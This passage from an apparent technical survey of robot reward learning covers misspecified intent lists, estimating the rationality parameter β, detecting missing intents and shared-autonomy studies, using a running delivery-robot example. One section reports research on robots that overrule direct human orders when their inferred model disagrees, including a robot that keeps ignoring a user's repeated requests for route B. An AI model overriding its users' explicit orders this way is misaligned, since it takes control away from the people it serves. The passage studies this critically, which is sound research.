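The median regret was 0 in every class, so the error usually did no harm. A few cases, with regret as high as 24.7, raised the average in the last class. The worst errors occur when the person picks the best of several bad options and the robot compares that choice only with better ones. The choice then looks like the worst available, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

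Freedman and colleagues also proved that the average regret is zero when the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to mistake the first set for the second as the second for the first. The second condition is hard to meet in practice. According to *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020), robots typically assume that people can demonstrate anything the robot can physically do, so most errors go in one direction.

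Jonnavittula and Losey consider someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. The joystick is hard to use, and the person's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have spilled none, it will conclude that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational user, overestimating the person's options can make the robot certain of the wrong reward function, while underestimating them can at worst leave its earlier beliefs unchanged.

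The method therefore compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions or ones that need fewer joystick commands. Nearly all of these would spill more coffee, so the robot can tell that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with 10 people and three tasks, the method estimated the reward more accurately and led to better robot behavior than standard Bayesian IRL. Some of its settings may need adjusting for each environment.

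Freedman and colleagues instead lean toward assuming a large set of options. In their simulations, assuming too many options tended to make the robot underconfident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey found that it made the robot overconfident. The studies used different tasks and generated the options differently, so they don't show whether assuming too many options is generally safer than assuming too few. The table above suggests that the choice should depend on whether the person can reach the best option. Extra options did no harm on average when the person could, and some harm when they couldn't. Someone struggling with a joystick may be unable to reach the best option, so the cautious method suits assistive robots.

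### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A robot also needs to know how the user's wishes lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They prove that, for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward function.

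In the noisy-choice model, for example, a user who wants "fast" but has a β of −1, and so tends to make bad choices, takes A, B and C with probabilities of 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5%. A user who wants "low traffic" and has a β of 1 takes them with exactly the same probabilities, so the robot can't tell the two users apart however many trips it observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this kind of ambiguity. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes very little extra code, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as the claim that the person wants to do exactly what they did.

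The paper proposes adding "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about people that observation can't supply. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Requiring β to be positive is one example. An intent list is another, because it contains what an engineer thinks a user might plausibly want.

#### Which errors the inference tolerates

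Even with such assumptions, the model of the user will be slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors still lead to a suitable reward function, given unlimited data. The noisy-choice model tolerates errors fairly well. If only β is wrong, the inferred reward function still ranks every policy correctly. If the user chooses in some other way but takes the best action more often than any other, the robot still identifies the best policy. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no errors. None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world.

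This tolerance for a wrong β doesn't extend to confidence calculated from a fixed list. A wrong β has the same effect as rescaling the rewards, but a fixed list contains no rescaled copies of its entries, so the error changes the confidence instead. After the 12 trips by A and 8 by C, "fast" ranks first for any positive β, but the robot's confidence in it is 69% with β = 0.1 and 99.99999% with β = 2.

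Other errors change the robot's answer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who plans at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to consider. A robot that assumes noisy choice infers that the near reward can't be much smaller than the far one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming noisy choice did much more damage than the differences between types of irrationality did when the robot knew the type.

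Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that any error in the discount factor or the world model, however small, can make the inferred reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. For example, suppose a reward function gives an extra 900 for entering a state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel out (900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0) and don't affect behavior. With a discount factor of 0.91, they add up to −10, which would outweigh all the delivery robot's ordinary rewards. A robot that uses the wrong discount factor can't tell from behavior whether such a pair belongs in the reward function.

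#### The case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give the best reply to these results. They agree that a small error can ruin the inference, but their example of this changes the person's behavior at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe. Real biases are unlikely to do that. Under a further condition, they prove that

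average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) · average KL divergence

The divergence is between how the person actually chooses and how the model predicts they will choose. The constant c comes from the condition, which is called strong log-concavity. This condition means, roughly, that if raising a reward weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. When the bound holds, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. In tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

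Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor measure because two reward functions with tiny weights can be very close by it and still rank every policy in the opposite order. They also note that the proof assumes only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues show with a simple navigation example that the condition itself can also fail. The optimistic result therefore seems a reasonable guide to typical errors, but it isn't a guarantee for a particular robot and user.

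*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when demonstrators act as if their reward function were slightly different from their real one, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrators do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modeling human errors assumes that people's behavior stays the same over time. Someone who has just moved to the area may take C for a week before discovering A, and a robot that treats those trips as settled choices will become confident too soon.

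### When a short list is the better choice

A short list can protect a robot from some of these errors. The result about discount factors depends on pairs of reward functions like the one with the 900 and the 1,000. If the list contains only ordinary delivery preferences, the robot can't infer anything so strange. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions for this reason, but add that the true one must stay in it, which is hard to ensure.

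A short list also needs less evidence. Suppose an engineer replaces the two intents with all six ways of assigning the rewards 2, 1 and 0 to the three routes. With equal priors and β = 1, the probability that A is the best route rises more slowly:

| Times the user has chosen A | Two intents | Six intents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 99.75% | 95.0% |

The longer list doesn't help with the user who takes C on wet days, because it still has no intent that depends on the weather. After the 20 trips, the robot is 98.2% confident that the user ranks A first, C second and B last. A user with this intent would take C on 24.5% of trips, so the chance of eight or more trips by C is about 9%. The chance of no trips by B is 15%. Neither result would raise much suspicion. The robot is still wrong on every wet day, but the extra intents have made the error harder to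 detect.

A short list is the better choice when an engineer has good evidence that it covers what users want, as with a machine that sorts parcels into one of three bins. It also suits tasks where demonstrations are hard to collect, provided that the robot checks how well the most likely intent fits the user's behavior. But the list's coverage limits how much confidence the robot can justify. If 5% of users want something that isn't listed, and their behavior looks the same as everyone else's, the robot can't justify more than 95% confidence however many demonstrations it observes.

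### What false confidence costs

A robot that is 99.97% confident in "fast" expects to lose an average of 0.0007 per trip by taking A. If the user's rewards on wet days are 0, 1 and 2, and 40% of days are wet, the real average loss is 0.8, more than a thousand times as much. The robot's 95% and 99% values-at-risk are both 0. It has no reason to ask a question, because it expects the answer to be worth only 0.0007. These safeguards all rely on the same posterior, so they all fail when it is wrong.

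A direct order may not help either. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot treats each order as evidence about what the person wants, then does what it now considers best, even if that isn't what the person ordered. Suppose the delivery robot works this way and, on the next wet day, the user orders it to take C. Its confidence in "fast" falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%, so it takes A. "Low traffic" would become the more probable intent only after the fifth order for C in a row.

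A user who wants route B could order it every day, and the robot would keep taking another route unless the intents "fast" and "low traffic" were exactly tied. Each order would leave the robot's probabilities for the two intents unchanged, and whatever those probabilities are, either A or C has an average reward at least as high as B's.

Disobedience can be useful when the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot never does worse on average than one that follows every order, and that it does better if the person makes mistakes. They call the difference the autonomy advantage. For the delivery robot, suppose the user gives orders according to the noisy-choice model with β = 1, and compare a robot that always takes A with one that obeys:

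| What the user wants | Always takes A | Follows every order | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | 2.00 | 1.58 | +0.42 |
| A on dry days, C on wet days | 1.20 | 1.58 | −0.38 |

The robot's confidence could be the same in both rows, so it can't tell from that number whether disobeying will help.

Milli and colleagues simulated the same problem with actions described by random features. When the robot's model lacked features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. It treated orders given for reasons outside its model as mistakes and overruled them. When the model had irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right model. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum possible. They concluded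 that having too many features is far better than having too few.

The study also found that a wrong β can change the actions of a robot that averages over the posterior, but not those of a robot that plans with the single reward function that best explains the orders. Averaging is still the best method when the model is right.

The later experiments by Tien and colleagues are evidence against adding features freely. When a robot had to reach a target, removing irrelevant features such as joint angles greatly improved its behavior, and the more of them the researchers left in, the worse it behaved. The results probably differ from those of Milli and colleagues because of how the features varied. Milli and colleagues drew every feature independently at random, so an irrelevant feature couldn't match a relevant one for long. In the reaching task, the irrelevant features were correlated with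 success during training, and the robot then moved into situations where the correlation no longer held. An engineer who adds the weather to the delivery robot's model should therefore also collect data from trips in which rain doesn't always coincide with something else, such as heavy traffic.

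## Detecting that no listed intent fits

Comparing the listed intents with each other can't show that all of them are wrong, but the rationality parameter β can give a warning. Most of the calculations so far used a fixed β for the user. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate β together with the reward function, and called the estimate "situational confidence". It should be high when the person acts on a listed intent, because their choices look fairly consistent under that intent, and low when their intent is missing, because their choices look erratic under every listed one.

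### Estimating β together with the intent

The robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of reward weights θ and rationality β. After each choice, it applies Bayes' rule to both at once:

b_new(θ, β) = P(choice | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Σ P(choice | θ′, β′) · b(θ′, β′)

The sum is over all combinations, and the likelihood comes from the noisy-choice formula. Every θ must have the same length, because β values can't be compared between rewards on different scales. The robot raises an alarm if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a threshold ε.

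Depending on the task, the robot can then stop and ask, ignore the input and carry on with what it was doing, or plan with the updated probabilities as they are. At β = 0, every choice is equally likely under every intent, so the robot learns nothing from the input and keeps its earlier beliefs.

The delivery robot's user, who took A on 12 dry days and C on eight wet ones, shows what the estimate adds. The β that best fits "fast" makes the average predicted reward equal the observed average of 24 / 20 = 1.2:

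| | β fixed at 1 | β fitted to "fast" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | 0.30 | |
| Confidence in "fast" | 99.97% | 92% | |
| Trips by A | 13.3 | 8.8 | 12 |
| Trips by B | 4.9 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Trips by C | 1.8 | 4.8 | 8 |

The drop in β suggests that something is wrong, even though the posterior still gives "fast" a probability of 92%. A user who wanted "fast" and chose with β = 1 would produce a fitted β this low in only about 1% of sets of 20 trips. For "low traffic", the best-fitting β is 0, the lowest value allowed.

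The 92% comes from using β = 0.30 for both intents. If the robot instead starts with equal probabilities for the nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 that Bobu and colleagues used, its confidence in "fast" is a more sensible 68%. But after 100 trips in the same proportions, that confidence rises to 95%. With the single fitted value, which is still 0.30, it reaches 99.9995%.

The table also shows how the formula treats a missing intent as noise. It can fit the eight trips by C only with a higher rate of mistakes, which would also lead the user to take B more often. The fitted model predicts B on about a third of trips. Under that model, the chance of seeing no trips by B in 20 is 0.04%, so an engineer should still check the route counts after fitting β.

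### Demonstrations on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who guided a seven-jointed arm by hand, moving a cup from a shelf to a table past a laptop. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It included 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β. To approximate the noisy-choice formula, the researchers used 1,500 sample paths, each the best for a random set of weights. They say this shortcut has no theoretical justification but works well in practice.

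| Instruction to participants | Feature known? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High β for the right weights in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low β for all weights |
| Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting position | No | Low β for some demonstrations, but high β for "avoid the laptop" in others |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear peak from one demonstration, right weights from all 12 together |

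In the third test, some people's paths happened to stay clear of the laptop as well, and the robot confidently drew the wrong conclusion. Pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered β again, because other people had passed close to the laptop. A home robot with one user who always starts from the same place might never see a counterexample.

The fourth test had the opposite error. The robot's table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path dropped straight down and then stayed low. Most people lowered the cup gradually. Their intent was on the list, but their idea of "close to the table" differed from the engineer's formula, so their movements looked noisy to the robot.

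### A faster version for physical corrections

The joint update is too slow while a person is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficiently the push changed the robot's features:

1. The robot works out how the push changes the features of its planned path, for instance by bringing the cup closer to the table.
2. It finds u*, the smallest push that would have made the same change.
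3. It compares u* with the actual push u:

   β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

   Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort.
4. It converts β̂ into a probability p that a known feature explains the push, using earlier pushes for which the researchers knew the answer. The size of the feature change also affects p.
5. It scales the usual correction update by p:

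   θ_new = θ_old + α · p · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Suppose the robot knows only about height, sideways movement doesn't affect height, k = 2 and λ = 1. If a person pushes 4 units down and 0.5 sideways, only the sideways part is wasted, so β̂ is 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4. For a push of 1 unit down and 4 sideways, β̂ is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06, so the person probably wasn't trying to change the height. If p is then 0.1, a push that would have raised the height weight by 0.4 raises it by 0.04.

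With this formula, doubling the force of a push without changing its angle cuts β̂ to a quarter, so a frustrated user's push may look harder to explain than a calm user's.

To provide labeled pushes, another 12 people corrected one thing at a time: the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. β̂ was then recalculated with features hidden from the robot, and it was significantly higher when the robot knew the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The pushes that the robot couldn't explain still changed its known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false.

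The main user study had 12 participants and four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants corrected both a robot that estimated β and one that used a fixed β.

| Measure | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired features | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.999) |
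| How far the weights wandered during learning | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |

Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding them or at completing the task, which makes sense, because a robot that ignores a correction hasn't learned what the person wanted. The missing features in this study, height and angle, were also among those in the labeled pushes, so the results don't show how well the thresholds work for a kind of preference the researchers hadn't thought of.

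### Returning control to the user

For a person steering an arm by remote control, a wrong interpretation does immediate harm, because the robot pulls toward the wrong goal. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, used β to decide how much the robot should help. Their system, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), estimates a separate β for each known intent:

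β̂ = t·k / (2 · (λ + wasted cost))

Here t is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions the user controls, and λ is now a small constant that keeps β̂ finite for a perfect path. The wasted cost is the cost of the user's path so far, plus the cost of the best way to finish, minus the cost of the best path from the start. Multiplying by t accounts for every user's wasted cost growing over time.

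The user's share of control is 1 or 1/β̂, whichever is smaller, where β̂ is the estimate for the most likely intent. Suppose k = 3, λ is negligible and 20 steps have passed. If the user's excess cost under that intent is 5, β̂ is 6 and the robot supplies five-sixths of the movement. If the excess cost is 60, β̂ is 0.5 and the user has full control. When β̂ is below a threshold for every known intent, the robot concludes that an intent is missing from its list.

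Zurek and colleagues showed why the posterior can't be used to detect that the user's goal isn't on the list. They moved a simulated arm along the best path to an unlisted goal. The robot's probability for one of the listed goals quickly went to 1, which would have taken all control away from the user. But the β̂ values stayed low for both listed goals, so CASA would have left the user in control.

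In a simulated study, 11 people used a keyboard to steer the arm to a goal the robot knew, to a goal it didn't know, and through a pouring motion it didn't know. The study compared CASA against unassisted steering and an older method that gives more help as the arm approaches the predicted goal.

- **Known goal:** CASA required fewer key presses and led to less error than no help, and did about as well as the older method.
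- **Unknown tasks, before learning:** CASA required less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to less error (p = 0.005) than the older method. It was almost the same as no help, as intended.
- **Unknown tasks, after learning:** Each participant gave five demonstrations of each new task, and the robot learned a cost function from them with IRL. Users then needed significantly fewer key presses than without help. For the unknown goal, error didn't improve.

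In the pouring task, smooth movement was a misleading sign that the robot had understood the user. The older method produced more efficient paths than the others, apparently because it forced people toward the wrong goal and stopped them from pouring.

The participants gave their demonstrations at a fixed point, so the study tested whether the robot could assist with an unfamiliar task and learn it, but not whether it would have asked for them at the right moment. *GUIDER* (2026), which estimates what object a remote operator wants to grasp, cites this approach as a way to decide when a robot should help. *GUIDER* outputs a probability distribution over feasible grasps, which other control systems can use. A system that used such a distribution to decide when to help would still need a separate check like β̂, for the reason Zurek and colleagues demonstrated.

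### Adding goals while the person works

A robot can also avoid relying on one list for the whole task. Belsare and colleagues use a camera system that builds its list from the objects on the table. They found that methods with a wrong or unknown set of intents frustrated users and hindered their performance. But a robot can't use a list of objects to distinguish between picking up a sponge to clean a plate and picking it up to put it away.

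In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes goals such as "open the oven", and the robot weights them by how well the user's joystick movements fit each one. If the movements fit none of the goals, the robot returns full control to the user. From time to time, the language model proposes a new set of goals based on the scene and on which goals the user has completed or rejected. For example, it can propose "put food in the oven" once the oven is open. In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time they spent steering and improved their satisfaction compared with existing methods.

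A language model's common sense is a good source of likely goals, but it is less useful when a user's goal is unusual. For example, someone who wants to throw away unopened mustard may have to do it without the robot's help. The skills that the language model wrote also had small errors, which users had to correct as they went.

### Teaching a missing feature

Some missing intents involve features of how to do a task, not which task to do. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that people should teach these features directly, because no data set of behavior can reflect every person, place and task. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot updates its reward function as usual if β̂ is above a threshold, and asks the person to teach it a new feature if β̂ is below it.

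In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the person teaches the robot a new feature by moving its arm. To teach "distance from the laptop", they hold the arm directly above the laptop and then move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The robot assumes that the feature falls steadily during the movement, so every earlier position should score higher than every later one. A movement with 21 recorded positions gives 210 such comparisons. A neural network learns a score from them, and a second training rule gives all the movements the same starting score and the same final score. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and then reinterprets the push it couldn't explain.

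Alternatively, the robot can start with a flexible neural network and learn the reward from raw positions. This avoids relying on a list of features that may be incomplete, but many reward functions fit the same few demonstrations. A single demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop, for example, might equally mean that the person likes curved paths. In experiments with a real arm, learning the missing feature first gave a reward function that generalized better than one learned from raw positions. The advantage was less clear when novices taught every feature from scratch in simulation.

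This kind of teaching wouldn't help the delivery robot, because its user can't lead it gradually from a wet day to a dry one. A plain rain feature wouldn't be enough either, as the weather example showed.

### Features whose importance depends on context

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) deals with this kind of preference. It assumes that a person's priorities stay the same while the context changes how much each feature matters. Someone who cares about safety wants the robot to keep away from a hot stove but doesn't mind how close it gets to a cold one. The robot learns a reshaped version of each feature that depends on the rest of the situation. The paper calls these "calibrated features", where "calibrated" does not refer to confidence.

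To teach the robot a reshaped feature, the person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a single feature, or that there is no difference. For the delivery robot, one reshaped feature could reward speed on dry days and treat all routes alike on wet ones, while another could score routes by traffic on wet days and treat them alike on dry ones. Their sum matches what the user wants, giving A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 on dry days and 0, 1 and 2 on wet days, plus a constant. The robot can work out for itself that rain matters, but only if it has a record of rain.

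In simulation, the robot reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth as many questions about overall preferences, and with five to ten of these questions it was up to 15% better. These question counts exclude the 100 or 300 answers that every method first received from the simulated person as preparation. Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about a sharp utensil. Their ratings of the result improved with more answers but leveled off between 50 and 100 answers.

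Six of the 12 people had broadly the same preference about how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person. The other six had five different preferences among them. An engineer who listed only the most common preference would have covered half the group.

### False alarms and silence

Whether a low β is a reason to ask for a new intent depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose the delivery robot raises an alarm when the fitted β is below 0.5 for both intents. The approximate chance of an alarm after 20 trips is:

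| User | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Wants "fast" and chooses with β = 1 | 5% |
| Wants "fast" and chooses with β = 0.3 | 76% |
| Wants A on dry days and C on wet days (40% wet) | 74% |
| Wants the main road, which has always been route A | 0% |

The alarm can go off for a careless user as well as for one whose intent isn't on the list. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very noisy operator doing a familiar task may seem to be doing a new one, and Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't separate a missing intent from a wrong model of how people choose. The pattern of errors helps distinguish the two users, since the careless one would take B on about a third of trips. An engineer can also measure a user's normal β on a task with a known goal and look for a drop from that level.

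#### Inattention to a listed feature

A low β can also mean that the user neglected one of several features the robot already knows. Merker and colleagues find such features by using one β per feature, and their robot then asks for new demonstrations. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks the user to choose between two motions. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones and sets the weights of irrelevant ones close to zero. Its questions then focus on the neglected features.

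In simulation, the reward function learned after five questions did 13.0% better than one learned with a standard method. In a study with 12 people, results improved with either the new starting point or an explanation of what to attend to, and improved most with both. The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study didn't test whether it could identify them itself. If the robot wrongly treats a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discards a correct weight. The method also assumes that the candidates already include every relevant feature, so it can't add a missing one.

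#### Lists that explain too much

The longer list of six intents described earlier would keep the robot from detecting the error but would not correct it. The intent on that list that ranks A first, C second and B last fits the weather-dependent user with a β of 1.06. This is almost exactly the value expected from an ordinary user, so the robot has no reason to ask anything.

*Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input* (Bobu, 2020) calls this confusion of a missing intent with noise the method's greatest drawback. More varied evidence makes it less likely that one wrong intent explains everything, but how much is enough is an open question. For this user, β would never reveal the error, because more of the same trips would leave its fitted value at 1.06. The route counts eventually would. If the intent were right, the user would take B on 8% of trips,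 and the chance of never seeing it in 100 trips would be only 0.02%.

The error is harder to detect when the user wants the main road and the robot lists "fast" but not "main road". Every trip by A then raises the robot's β for "fast", and the route counts also fit perfectly, so the robot can't detect the error from either.

### How much of the coverage problem β solves

Israelsen and colleagues wanted a coverage score that would rise when someone added a relevant variable to the robot's model. The fitted β rises from 0.30 to the highest value the robot allows when an engineer adds the weather-dependent intent, but it also rises to 1.06 when the engineer adds the wrong ranking of A, C and B. β measures how well the best intent fits the evidence so far, and a model can fit that evidence well while leaving out a relevant variable.

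They also wanted equivalent models to get the same score. The raw β fails this requirement because it depends on the scale of the features. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues work around this by comparing each β̂ with values from labeled pushes on the same scale.

Even an imperfect alarm can raise the confidence a robot can justify. Suppose 20% of users want something that isn't listed, which limits the robot to 80% confidence if it can't tell them from the rest. Now suppose the alarm catches 74% of them and goes off for 5% of everyone else, as in the table. If it stays silent, the share with an unlisted intent falls to

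0.20 × 0.26 / (0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 6.4%

The limit on the robot's confidence rises to about 94%. But if half of the users with unlisted intents never set off the alarm, like the one who wants the main road, the limit is only 86%.

The engineer therefore needs to know how often the alarm would detect a missing intent. One way to estimate this is to hide a known intent from the robot, as Bobu and colleagues did with features, but the estimate can be far too high. If the engineer removes "fast" from the delivery robot's list and tests users who want it, β for "low traffic" falls to 0 and the alarm goes off almost every time. This is the easiest case to detect because "fast" and "low traffic" are opposites. The engineer could wrongly conclude from this test that a silent alarm almost proves the list is complete, even though the same alarm would miss every user who wants the main road.
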